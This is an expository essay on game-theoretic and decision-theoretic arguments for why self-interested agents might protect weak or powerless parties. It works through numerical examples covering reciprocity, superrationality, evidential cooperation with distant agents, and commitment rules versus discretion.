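Suppose that in each period Ann needs help with probability q, and otherwise her neighbour Ben does. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Both value a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. If either refuses to help, neither ever helps again.

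An average future period is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 to Ann, and all the future periods together are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times as much. When Ben needs help, she should give it if

9 × (4q − 1) ≥ 1,

which means that q must be at least 10/36, or about 28%.

| Ann's chance of needing help | Average value of a period | Value of all later periods | Will she pay 1 to help Ben now? |
|---|---|---|---|
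| 20% | −0.20 | −1.8 | no |
| 26% | 0.04 | 0.36 | no |
| 28% | 0.12 | 1.08 | yes |
| 50% | 1.00 | 9 | yes |

At 26%, Ann would gain on average if both of them honoured the arrangement, but she will back out when her turn to help comes.

The same condition applies to Ben, so the arrangement lasts only if each of them needs help between about 28% and 72% of the time. If helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the recipient, and the discount factor is β, each person's chance of needing help must be at least c/(β × (b + c)). If help is worth 10 units instead of 3, the minimum is about 10%. The minimum is always above zero, so Ann has no selfish reason to help a neighbour who always needs help and can never give it.

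### The Provider–Recipient game

Vanderschraaf's own game has a whole community in place of two neighbours. Eriksson describes the version in his book *Strategic Justice*. In each round, chance pairs up the members and gives them roles:

- A *provider* produces a good and decides how much of it to offer her partner.
- An *active recipient* can accept the offer or reject it, and rejecting it destroys the good.
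- An *inactive recipient* can do nothing, so the provider can safely keep everything, at least in that round.

The community's rule is to offer half to any innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. A member becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and reject offers from guilty ones, however generous. Other people will therefore later punish a provider who cheats an inactive recipient.

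If everyone is sometimes inactive, everyone can do better under this rule, which also covers inactive recipients, than under a rule of sharing only with active ones. Vanderschraaf considers a member whose partner is inactive whenever she is a provider. Even this member prefers the broader rule if she is herself inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

One way to arrive at that figure is to suppose that the value of a share is the square root of its size, so that half a good is worth about 0.71 of a whole one. Sharing then costs the provider 0.29 and brings the recipient 0.71. If she is inactive 29% of the time and a provider for the rest, her gains and losses balance. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to the 28% for Ann and Ben, whose game has different payoffs and includes impatience.)

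Vanderschraaf concludes that justice as mutual advantage may even include too many parties. Without the Contribution Requirement, the theory might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

### What if everyone can see who will never recover?

Vanderschraaf's game shows that self-interested people can keep up a rule of sharing with those who never contribute. A related game of Sugden's helps with the separate question of whether they would choose that rule. He based it on the collections that workers in some British working-class communities took up for sick colleagues before the welfare state. A worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and with it his claim to help, until he next makes a required contribution. Sugden represents the essential idea of Vanderschraaf's game by adding a few members who can never contribute but always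 count as in good standing.

Suppose there are 100 workers and 10 people who permanently need help. In each period half the workers also need help, and the other half share the task of helping. The payoffs and the discount factor are the same as for Ann and Ben, and a worker who refuses to do his share never gets help again.

| Rule | Average result per worker per period | Value of all later periods |
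|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Help everyone | 0.90 | 8.1 |
| Help workers only | 1.00 | 9.0 |

Under the broad rule, 50 helpers look after 60 people, so each gives up 1.2 units on average. A worker who refused would lose 8.1 units, so the rule is self-enforcing. But the rule with the exception is also self-enforcing, and each worker is 0.1 units better off under it.

Eriksson's main criticism is that rational egoists would prefer to share with everyone except the permanently inactive, and Vanderschraaf gives them no reason to set up a system that punishes people for leaving the inactive out. She observes that a group can sustain almost any behaviour with suitable punishments. This seems right, so the stability of a broad rule is weak evidence that anyone has a selfish reason to adopt it.

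But a difference of 0.1 units is small, and two kinds of uncertainty could outweigh it. First, the group may sometimes mistake a sick worker for someone who will never recover and refuse him help for that period. If it wrongly refuses a fraction e of the workers who need help, the average result of the narrower rule falls from 1 to 1 − e. The exception then improves the average result only if the group wrongly refuses fewer than one in ten of these workers.

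Workers might also fear becoming permanently disabled themselves. Someone permanently unable to work would get 3 units in every period under the broad rule, worth 30 in total, and nothing under the exception. If the number of such people stays at ten, a worker should prefer the broad rule if her own risk exceeds about 0.37% per period (0.1 / (0.9 × 30)).

Neither argument protects people whom the group can identify from birth. The workers could help everyone who had once contributed and exclude everyone who never had. Eriksson thinks it is usually rather easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled, so uncertainty about who they are won't protect them for long.

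She also considers the reply that these people do contribute. Sometimes they do, because a person's ability to work depends partly on how other people have arranged things. Someone who can't walk can do many more jobs in a town with ramps. But a self-interested town will build ramps only if the extra work is worth more to it than the ramps cost. Others suggest that vulnerable people contribute by loving those who provide for them. Eriksson replies that this would make a person's survival depend on being lovable, and that providers could abuse such people without losing anything.

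Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections: that such a theory can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first. Van Schoelandt concedes the second, so he thinks defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. The third depends on conditions such as those in the workers' example, and he thinks it needs further research.

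Sugden gives a plausible account of how the broad rule might arise anyway. He denies that the relationship between someone who can give aid and someone who can't is mutually advantageous, because no tacit agreement for mutual aid would arise between them. But once workers help each other, it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Self-interest can then sustain the broader rule, even though it would not have led the group to choose it.

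### Will the strong treat you as you treated the weak?

Another argument, which has circulated in online discussions of game theory, relies on fear of someone stronger. Civilization B discovers a weaker civilization, A. If B treats A well, each gets 2 units. If B exploits A, B gets 3 and A gets 0, and A can't retaliate. Later a still stronger civilization, C, discovers B and has the same choice. The sequence continues with D, E and so on.

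Suppose everyone treats a weaker civilization well if it has treated others well. B then gives up 1 unit by sparing A, but avoids losing 2 when the stronger C arrives. Unlike rotating majorities, A and B never change places, so B's reward has to come from a third party.

Suppose B gives up 1 unit by being kind to A, would lose 2 units if exploited later, and raises its chance of good treatment by s through that kindness. B gains overall from being kind when 2s is above 1, so s must be above 50%, which is demanding. If B thinks there is a 90% chance that someone stronger will turn up, an 80% chance that the newcomer will learn what happened to A, and a 70% chance that it will follow the rule, s is only 50.4%, even if B would have no chance of good treatment otherwise. If being exploited would lose B 20 units instead of 2, however, s only needs to be above 5%.

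The rule also needs more careful wording than it usually gets, because it has to excuse those who exploit only the guilty, as Vanderschraaf's rule does. Suppose B exploits A, and C considers exploiting B as a punishment. If D looks only at how C treated B, C will gain 1 unit now and lose 2 later by punishing B, so C will spare B. Then nobody punishes B, and B had no reason to spare A. D must therefore know what B did to A as well as what C did to B, and may even need to know whether A was innocent. These records could be hard to find, especially if the victims have not survived.

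Even with perfect records, another stable outcome is for everyone to exploit everyone weaker. A civilization that is kind in that world gives up 1 unit and gets nothing for it. Supporters of the argument expect agents to move to the better outcome once enough of them have changed their behaviour. That may be true, but it gives no selfish reason to be among the first. (Some versions appeal instead to agents who reason alike and so choose alike, which is a different argument.)

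### An agent that is sure of being the strongest

An agent that is certain nobody stronger will ever arrive gets no reason from this argument to protect the weak. For that agent, s is zero, and it gains 1 unit by exploiting the weak.

If everyone knows that E will be the strongest civilization of all, D gains nothing by sparing C, and the same reasoning extends back to B and A. Basu (2021) notes in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* that conventions that rely on self-interest break down in games like the prisoner's dilemma when the players know which move will be the last. The four-member committee's rule would break down in the same way if everyone knew its closing date.

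With the original payoffs, an agent should exploit the weak if it is more than 50% confident of being the strongest, however good the records are. With 20 units at stake, it would have to be more than 95% confident. The argument therefore gives some reason to protect the weak to an agent that could lose a great deal and has explored little of its surroundings. That reason weakens as the agent keeps looking and finds nobody stronger.

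One participant in these discussions wrote a small simulation in which agents with unequal power play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their points count as power, and power changes what they can win from each other. Agents have reputations and can die. Cooperative agents defect first only against aggressors, meaning agents that have defected first against a non-aggressor.

In the most common result under the default settings, a significant number of cooperative agents survived and almost all the aggressive ones died out. But very occasionally, especially after changes to the settings, the only survivor was an "Opportunist". This agent follows the purest form of the narrow exception, copying the last move of stronger partners and always defecting against weaker ones.

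The simulation is very weak evidence. Its author called it a deliberately minimal first version, had not finished analysing it, and did not report how often each result occurred. A commenter asked why agents would judge each other by this standard of aggression rather than another. The question matters because the program assumes both the standard and the reputations that make it work. At most, the results show that cooperative agents who recognize aggressors *can* outlast those who prey on the weak.

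### Prudence and moral concern

A further weakness of prudential protection is that fear of a reversal can also give an agent a reason to keep weak parties from gaining power. In the town council example, a 10% chance of a reversal is enough reason to hear the powerless group, since refusing loses 1.1 units on average. But if the council could give up 0.4 units to make sure the group never gained a say, it could safely refuse and come out 0.6 units ahead.

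A council has no such reason if it values the harm to the group at 1 unit or more, because it then gains nothing from the exception even when the group will certainly remain powerless. Hume's distinction between justice and humanity also requires a smaller concession than it might seem. Sugden argues that Hume considered a father's duty to care for his children as strict as the duty to repay a debt, though the two duties arise from different feelings.

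Receiving protection is still different from having a claim to it. Van Schoelandt notes that some critics would object to a theory that delivered material benefits to vulnerable people only by accident or as something owed to others. If the workers help someone because they fear losing their own insurance, she gets the same food as she would if they helped her for her own sake, but she will lose it if they stop being afraid.

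Caring about a powerless party does not guarantee good results for it, though. Basu shows this with a game he calls Greta's Dilemma, after the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The first player chooses between farming and brick kilns, and the second between coal mining and dairy farming. Their choices also affect a future generation that cannot help or harm either of them.

| Choices | First player | Second player | Future generation |
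|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, coal | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Farming, dairy | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| Kilns, coal | 101 | 100 | 0 |
| Kilns, dairy | 101 | 101 | 4 |

If both players are selfish, the first runs kilns, the second chooses dairy, and the future generation gets 4. If the first player instead counts the future generation's payoff equally with his own, farming becomes better for him whatever the second player does. Their payoffs total 108 instead of 105 if the second player chooses dairy, and 102 instead of 101 if the second player chooses coal. But when the first player farms, the second prefers coal, so the future generation gets 2 instead of 4.

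The first player could avoid this by binding himself to run kilns, if the second player could see the commitment. She would then choose dairy, and his total would be 105 instead of 102. He does better by his own moral standard with a policy of running kilns than by choosing the kinder act each time.

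## Does an agent's choice of policy tell it anything about how others will choose?

Suppose twenty people receive the same letter, and each has to send back a C or a D without talking to the others. Each C earns the other nineteen $2 apiece, and each D earns its sender $5. According to the letter, the organiser picked them because they think alike about strange problems like this one. Each person cares only about how much money she gets.

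If everyone sends D, everyone gets $5. If everyone sends C, everyone gets 19 × $2, or $38. But whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by sending D.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts this game from one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on friends and colleagues and described in 1983. Hofstadter thought that everyone should send C. He compared choosing a letter to solving a division problem. A child works out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, and any other child who does the division correctly will also get 39. He argued that, likewise, reasoning that leads one participant to a letter will lead the others to the same letter. The only possible results are then $38 each or $5 each, so the answer must be C. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

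The argument is strongest for exact copies of one person, who can't reach different answers in identical circumstances. It still works if one copy gets the letter in a different typeface, but it weakens as the participants differ in ways that affect how they reason. Their reasons for acting also have to match. As Oesterheld points out, someone who cooperates because she accepts superrationality learns nothing from her choice about what people who dismiss the idea will do.

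### Why causal decision theorists disagree

A CDT agent sends D. Her letter has no effect on what the other nineteen write, so sending C just loses her $5. She can admit that sending C would be good news about the others, but she denies that this is a reason to do it.

She can also point to cases where acting for the sake of good news looks foolish. Oesterheld discusses one from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects them:

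| | People with the gene | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Gum-chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. Someone who gave up gum because of that higher death rate would avoid evidence that she has the gene, but she would lose the protection gum provides.

Oesterheld replies that in the gum case a gene causes both the chewing and the illness, whereas the participants' letters match because the participants reason in the same way. Some decision theories treat these cases differently, and so recommend both chewing gum and sending C. He also replies that the gene presumably works by making people want gum. A person who decides by studying the table isn't deciding as the people in the study did, so her decision is only weak evidence about her genes.

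The second reply defends EDT well, but it also limits how far superrationality applies. A participant who has thought hard about correlated choices is unlike one who decided on a whim, so her choice is evidence only about others who have thought about the problem in a similar way.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. A CDT agent might bind itself to cooperate with copies of itself made later, but, like Son-of-CDT, it would not extend this commitment to agents that already exist.

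### A choice between two groups

Even someone who accepts superrationality needs to know how much evidence her choice gives her about what others will choose. Suppose two groups each have 1 unit to spend. Each group can spend its unit on its own members, who then get 2 units of benefit, or on the other group, which then gets 5. The groups choose at the same time and never deal with each other again. The broad policy is to spend the unit wherever it does the most good, and the narrow exception leaves out the other group.

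Let r be the chance that the other group shares if this one shares, minus the chance that it shares if this one doesn't. Oesterheld uses this difference to measure the correlation between two agents' choices. A group that shares can expect 5 × r more units from the other but gives up the 2 units it could have had for itself. The broad policy is therefore better only if r is above 0.4.

| Chance the other group shares if this one does | Chance it shares if this one doesn't | r | Expected result of sharing | Expected result of the exception |
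|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

In the last row, the other group is very likely to share, but the exception is better by 2 units, the widest margin in the table, because this group's choice is no evidence of what the other group will do. The other group's sharing is a reason for this group to share only if it is more likely when this group shares.

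The threshold falls as the gains from sharing rise. If a shared unit were worth 20 to the other group, r would only have to exceed 0.1. But nobody has a reliable way to measure r. Oesterheld suspects there is no simple method, although people have decent intuitions about which decisions are correlated. He also says the conditions for superrationality usually don't hold on Earth, and that even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he wouldn't see his own decision as almost determining everyone else's.

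One problem is that people on Earth can often find out what others are doing. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict the replies to such letters almost perfectly and tells each participant that eighteen of the other nineteen will send D. Once a participant knows this, her own choice gives her almost no further evidence about the others, so she sends D. Nearly everyone hears a similar prediction and also sends D, which makes the prediction correct. They would all have done better without the information. An updateless agent would still send C, because that was the best policy before the postal worker spoke.

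The town council is in a similar position. Refusing to hear a powerless group gains it 0.79 units on average if the chance of a reversal is 1%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the council will one day need a hearing from the regional government, which would be worth 20 units. If the regional government never learns how the council behaved, the council should hear the group only if refusing would lower its estimate of its own chance of being heard by about 40 percentage points. That would be a large change even if the council knew nothing about the regional government. But the council can read the regional government's minutes, and after that its own decision will be very little evidence of how the regional government will act.

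### Exceptions that others could copy

If a participant's reasoning is evidence of how the others reason, then making an exception for herself is evidence that they are making exceptions for themselves. Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who proposes the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis would get $43 if everyone followed it, but his reason for the exception is that it benefits him, and the others don't share that reason. A participant called Dana who reasoned the same way would add an exception for people called Dana. If all twenty do this, everyone sends D and gets $5.

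Every group has outsiders, so every group can copy an exception for outsiders word for word. The exception does harm when other groups adopt it, unlike Dennis's, which fails because the others won't adopt it. In the two-group example with perfect correlation, each group gets 2 units instead of 5.

Oesterheld allows an agent to exclude only those who don't cooperate superrationally. This exclusion is safe because all the agents whose choices correlate with the agent's own know it will never apply to them. He thinks any further exclusion is risky, because an agent that looks for exclusions in its own favour has reason to expect others to do the same.

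That exception is large. Animals and small children don't reason about correlated choices, so they get nothing from this argument directly. They benefit only if some of the agents who cooperate care about them. The cooperating agents could also have terrible values. Oesterheld imagines twenty sadists who play the game for hours of torture instead of dollars. If they cooperate, each gets more hours, and their victims suffer more.

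The argument does cover weaker agents that reason in the right way, even if they can never repay those who help them. In Oesterheld's *donation ladder*, people stand in a line, and each can take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody knows her own position. If a hundred people all reason alike, a person who gives has a 99% chance of receiving $5 from the person before her. She can therefore expect $4.95, compared with $2 if everyone takes the $2.

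Oesterheld thinks a powerful civilization that could easily destroy a primitive one should treat its choice as evidence about what still more powerful civilizations will do when they find it. It might prefer to spare only civilizations above some level of power. But if it sets that level just low enough to include itself, a stronger civilization that reasons the same way will do the same, and the stronger civilization's threshold will exclude the first.

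The ladder fails if people know their positions. The first person has nobody before her and keeps the $2, so the second has no reason to give either, and the same is true of everyone after them. An agent that knows it is the strongest is in the first person's position. As with the postal worker, updateless agents would avoid this, because before they learned their positions they would all have chosen to give.

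A fixed level would also avoid the objection about drawing the line around oneself. If every civilization capable of this reasoning agreed to spare only others capable of it, none of them would lose anything. Unequal power is therefore less of an obstacle to the argument than the inability to reason about such choices.

### Cooperating with agents one will never meet

Oesterheld mainly has in mind agents we can't causally affect, in other parts of the universe or in other universes. If there are enough of them, some will reason as we do. Their choices matter to us if we care about what happens where they live.

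Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can either reduce it by 1 more unit or help create a society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 units to people elsewhere who value such things. One of those people may live where there is plenty of art but also a lot of suffering that he could easily reduce. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to help with the other's aim, even though neither will ever learn what the other did.

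The argument relies on a large number of agents to make up for weak correlations between their choices. If an agent's choice to help raises its estimate of the chance that each of a billion others will help by one percentage point, it should expect 10 million more helpers. It doesn't matter if 99.99% of all agents ignore the argument, as long as enough remain.

This idea is now also called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil use a toy model to show that large numbers are not enough. The model has a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice changes the chance that another agent will make the same choice by 0.2 percentage points if it shares your values and by 0.1 points if it doesn't.

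Taking the dollar gains your values about $21, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who do the same, while sharing gains them about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. But if your influence on those other agents were only 0.05 points, sharing would gain about $15, and taking the dollar would be better. With the rest of the model unchanged, sharing is better only if your choice gives you at least about a third as much evidence about agents with different values as about those who share yours.

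Adding more agents doesn't help if it increases both kinds in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues say the ratio is highly contested, and only one of them says it is high enough. This seems the weakest point in the argument. People with the same values often also share a history and habits of thought, so their choices plausibly correlate much more closely with each other's than with a stranger's.

If the ratio is high enough, the argument has demanding implications. Oesterheld concludes that everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities, with no extra weight for their own. Suppose two agents can each take 10 units or give the other 11. If each values the other's gains at 80% of its own, giving 11 units is worth only 8.8 to it, so both take 10 and miss a trade that would have given each 11.

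To cooperate superrationally with distant civilizations, an agent needs to know what they value, and people today have only rough guesses. Oesterheld therefore advises us to ensure that our descendants cooperate superrationally, since they will be smarter and better at finding out how to benefit others. This leaves the choice of whom to benefit to our descendants, and it relies on them still accepting a disputed decision theory.

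### Why the rules have to be simple

In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality), Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses how people could act on this idea. He calls the discussion highly speculative and explores what would follow if the idea worked. Calculating the ideal compromise for every decision would be too laborious and unreliable, so he suggests *cooperation heuristics*, simple rules that approximate it. For example, an agent could help other cooperators' values considerably when that requires little sacrifice, and avoid harming those values for small gains.

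Simple rules also help with the problem that no two agents are in exactly the same situation. Agents have different resources and knowledge, and some values are much easier to promote than others, so two agents may follow the same rule but act differently. Nguyen and colleagues describe one agent who chooses whether to clap her hands and another whose choice is explicitly about giving money away. If clapping gives somebody money, both agents can describe their choice as keeping or giving, and their choices are correlated again.

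But an agent that can choose how to describe its decision can choose a description that suits it. Gloor calls one form of this *superrationalizing*, in which an agent is mistaken about which rule guides its choice. The agent expects others to follow the rule it thinks it is following, but its choice is evidence only about agents guided by the same rule that actually guides it.

Suppose ten groups each have 1 unit to spend, and every unit spent on a popular project brings half a unit to each of nine groups and nothing to the tenth. The nine propose a neutral-sounding rule that everyone should do whatever helps the most groups. If all ten comply, each of the nine gains 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 units, while the tenth loses 1. But the nine like the rule because their tastes are common, and the tenth doesn't have that reason. If the tenth keeps its unit, the others gain 3.5 each instead of the 4 they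 expected.

Gloor warns that unusual groups can fool themselves too. The tenth group might support the project in the hope that its public spirit is evidence that others are public-spirited and will help with its unusual interests. This reasoning holds only if the group chose the project after carefully checking where its unit would do the most good. If it just joined a popular project, it should expect others to do the same, which would leave nobody helping it.

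The remedy is to pick a rule that would give everyone a fair share of the gains if everyone followed it carefully. Following it sometimes means helping a group with rare needs when a good opportunity arises. But in the ten-group example, each of the nine loses only half a unit by being unfair, so fear of driving away one unusual group won't do much to keep a large majority fair.

Gloor does not think a more inclusive rule is always better. He finds it reasonable to cooperate mostly with the value systems one knows best, since this makes it more likely that alien civilizations will cooperate with the ones *they* know. In the two-group example, suppose r is 0.6 and the other group's values are so unfamiliar that attempts to help it succeed only 30% of the time. If the other group knows as little about the first group's values, sharing brings the first group 0.3 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.9 units, less than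 the 2 it gets from keeping the unit, so both groups do better if neither shares with the other.

This exception is safer than Dennis's because it depends on what an agent knows rather than on who it is, but it still favours some agents over others. Gloor notes that many people understand simple value systems such as utilitarianism, while few know about more local ones. A utilitarian who proposes to help only familiar values should therefore ask whether she would still propose it if her own values were obscure.

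### Norms that strangers could work out

Another argument for broad policies relies less on how closely agents' choices correlate and more on focal points, like the shared principle in Kreps's account of a firm's culture. Oesterheld describes a prize that is paid only if exactly five of twenty people write in. If they have no way to tell themselves apart, the best they can do is each write in with a probability of one quarter, which succeeds about 20% of the time. But if their letters are numbered from 1 to 20, the people with numbers 1 to 5 can write in and the rest can stay quiet. The set 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12 would work just as well if everyone used it, but nobody would expect the others to think of it.

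Defenders of widely shared norms apply this to morality. They ask us to imagine beings from a huge variety of civilizations who all have to say whether stealing is good or bad, and who are all trying to give the same answer. The beings have no shared history, so they can rely only on what they know about civilizations in general. The argument is that they would settle on "bad":

1. A civilization needs its members to be able to plan, and they can't plan if anyone may take what they were going to use.
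2. A rule against stealing helps families within a town, towns within a country and countries within a larger alliance, so it spreads as groups join together.
3. The case for the opposite rule needs special assumptions, such as a civilization whose members never make separate plans.
4. The beings can all see that the first case is simpler, and each expects the others to see it.

The conclusion is only that stealing counts against an action, so stealing could still sometimes be justified. People can also know the focal answer without obeying it. Many drivers speed even though they could guess the expected answer to "Is speeding wrong?"

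On this view, civilizations that never meet could share some norms without bargaining or simulating each other, because each could work the norms out on its own. The most likely candidates are norms about boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home or visiting someone's planet. Respecting boundaries also requires much less knowledge of other people's values than Oesterheld's weighted sum does, and it gives some protection against an agent that exaggerates its preferences to gain more weight in the sum.

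### Could everyone agree to steal from outsiders?

A civilization that is happy to rob foreigners could object that the question treats stealing from members and stealing from outsiders as the same thing. If asked about them separately, it would say that the first is bad and the second is good, and it might expect other civilizations to say so too.

The reply is that groups are themselves members of larger systems. When one town robs another, that is stealing within the region, and a region full of raids will do worse than a peaceful one. Suppose a raid brings the raiders 2 units and takes 3 from the victims, and a town that expects raids spends 2 units on guards. If two towns raid each other, each ends up with 2 − 3 − 2 = −3. If neither does, both get 0. (Defenders concede that stealing from outsiders might still be less bad than stealing from members, perhaps because groups deal with each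 other less often.)

This is a good reply for towns of similar strength. But if one town is too strong for anyone to raid, it gains 2 units from each raid and loses nothing, so ending the raids would benefit the region but not the strong town. The reply also applies only when the parties belong to a larger system. Two civilizations that can never affect each other share no system that their quarrels could harm, so any reason for one to respect the other's wishes must come from elsewhere, such as correlated choices.

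Other civilizations might also never ask the same question. For example, in a civilization of countless programs that all serve a single aim, the programs might constantly shut each other down and take each other's resources, because asking permission would waste time. Stealing might never come up there as a moral issue. Defenders reply that they are only claiming what such beings would say *if* they were trying to agree on an answer, and that they don't assume anyone is trying.

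That answer saves the claim but makes it less useful. The people with numbered letters succeed because they all know about the prize and have numbers. A focal answer will not coordinate civilizations that never consider the question. Whoever picks the question also has considerable control over the answer, much as an agent can favour itself by choosing how to describe its decision.

A norm of protecting the powerless is harder to defend than a norm against stealing. Someone could argue that the focal answer is to exploit beings that have neither power nor powerful friends, since nobody able to object would lose. Defenders of the norm reply that most beings would want insurance in case they became powerless themselves, and would expect others to want it too. They admit they are less sure of this than of the norm against stealing, and the insurance would not appeal to a being certain it will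 never need it.

Nick Bostrom has suggested that there may be a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences or agreements largely determine what happens at the cosmic scale. He thinks people who build very capable AI may have moral and prudential reasons to make it respect the host's norms. If a host exists and can reward or punish newcomers, even an agent that rejects superrationality would have a strategic reason for restraint. But a host could be indifferent to newcomers, or could favour a norm of obeying the strong. People who have to guess its norms may also assume that it agrees with them.

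## Which exceptions should a policy keep, and when should it be revised?

An agent that wants a broad policy still has to decide which exceptions to include and how easily its successors can change the policy. It could avoid both decisions by writing nothing down and doing whatever looks best in each case. Economists call this *discretion*, and it seems hard to improve on for someone who is clever and means well.

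### Why doing the best thing each time can fail

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a fixed rule can do better than discretion even when a government shares its citizens' goals and knows exactly what its actions will do. One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose a house there is worth 3 units more to its owner than a house elsewhere, but a flood would eventually do it 10 units of damage, and a levee costs the town 6 units per house. Once the houses are there, a government with discretion builds the levee, because spending 6 units prevents 10 units of damage. People foresee this and build on the plain. The town ends up 3 units worse off per house than if the land had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would build there, because the flood damage would exceed the extra value of the location.

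Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public gains if anyone may copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would get few new drugs.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment is

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x),

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is unemployment when people expect the right amount, and λ is the strength of the effect of a surprise. Suppose u* is 5%, λ is 0.5, and society's loss is u + x²/20.

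| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.25 |
| 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government does best at that moment by choosing 5%. People work this out and expect 5%, so the country ends up in the third row, with more inflation than in the first row and no fewer people out of work. A government that had to keep prices stable would end up in the first row.

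The government in this model considers all the future effects of each decision, so shortsightedness isn't the cause. But people form their expectations before it decides, and nothing makes it consider how its way of deciding shaped them. Kydland and Prescott add that this can happen even when people predict policy imperfectly. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households, without the greedy despots and quarrelling factions that citizens have always complained about.

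This is an argument for firmness, but it leaves open how many exceptions a rule should contain. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", or set out in advance how to respond to different circumstances. A town could promise levees only for houses that already stood when it adopted the rule, and this exception would give nobody a reason to build a new house.

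### How much choice should a rule leave?

A rule that fixes every decision in advance prevents the decision-maker from using what they learn later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask how much choice to leave to someone who will later know more but also face temptation. They mainly discuss personal saving, but note that the results also apply to governments that are keener on spending than their citizens.

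Suppose a town has 100 units to divide between this year and next. This year's need, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and only the officials in office will know it. Citizens want to maximize θ log c + log k, where c is spending this year and k is what remains for next year. Officials care less about next year and maximize θ log c + 0.8 log k.

| This year's need (θ) | Spending citizens would want | Spending officials would choose freely | Spending under the best rule |
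|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The best rule lets officials spend what they like up to a cap of 55.6 units. They overspend a little when the need is small, but citizens accept this because spending then rises and falls with the need. Citizens would never want to spend more than 60, whatever the need, so officials who ask for more than that are always asking for too much. The cap is below 60 because most officials who want to spend nearly 60 are also asking for too much. It equals what citizens would choose to spend if the need were 1.25, the average of the needs for which the cap limits spending.

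Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a cap of this kind if needs have an upper limit. The cap alone is the best rule if (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the cap starts to bind. Here β is the weight officials give to next year, f(θ) is how likely a need of θ is, and F(θ) is the chance of a need no greater than θ. Many common distributions meet this condition, especially when temptation is weak. If greater needs become rarer too abruptly, a better rule might also forbid some middling amounts, or make officials waste some money when they claim a middling need so that others won't pretend to have it.

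The cap gets tighter as officials' priorities move further from the citizens'. If officials gave next year 90% of the proper weight, the cap would rise to 57.7. If they gave next year only 50%, the best rule would be to spend exactly 50 every year, whatever the need.

Unfortunately, this kind of rule allows no flexibility when the need is greatest. According to Amador and colleagues, this is because only the officials can observe the need. If outsiders could verify it, a contract could specify the right spending for each case, and temptation would no longer matter. Halac and Yared, who extend the analysis to shocks that persist across periods, observe that fiscal constitutions can't prescribe a policy for every contingency, so even a government prone to overspending may need some discretion.

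### What an escape clause is worth

An escape clause is an exception for emergencies. Suppose that following a policy does a town 1 unit of harm in a normal period and 30 in an emergency, and that one period in ten is an emergency. Each use of the exception does 5 units of harm, for example because people trust the town less afterwards.

| Rule | Cost in a normal period | Cost in an emergency | Average cost |
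|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 1 | 30 | 3.9 |
| An exception that others can verify | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| An unverifiable exception that officials always claim | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Verification turns the exception from the worst of the three rules into the best. The town could spend up to 25 units checking each genuine claim and still do no worse than it would with no exceptions.

Officials would claim the exception in a normal period, even though this costs 5 units to save 1, if they personally bore the cost of keeping the policy while the loss of trust fell mostly on other people. But some abuse is tolerable. If officials make false claims in a fraction f of normal periods, the average cost is 1.4 + 3.6f, which is below the 3.9 cost of having no exception unless f is above 69%. Even an exception that officials always claim is better than none if emergencies make up more than about 14% of periods.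 The reliability condition described earlier leads to the same kind of comparison.

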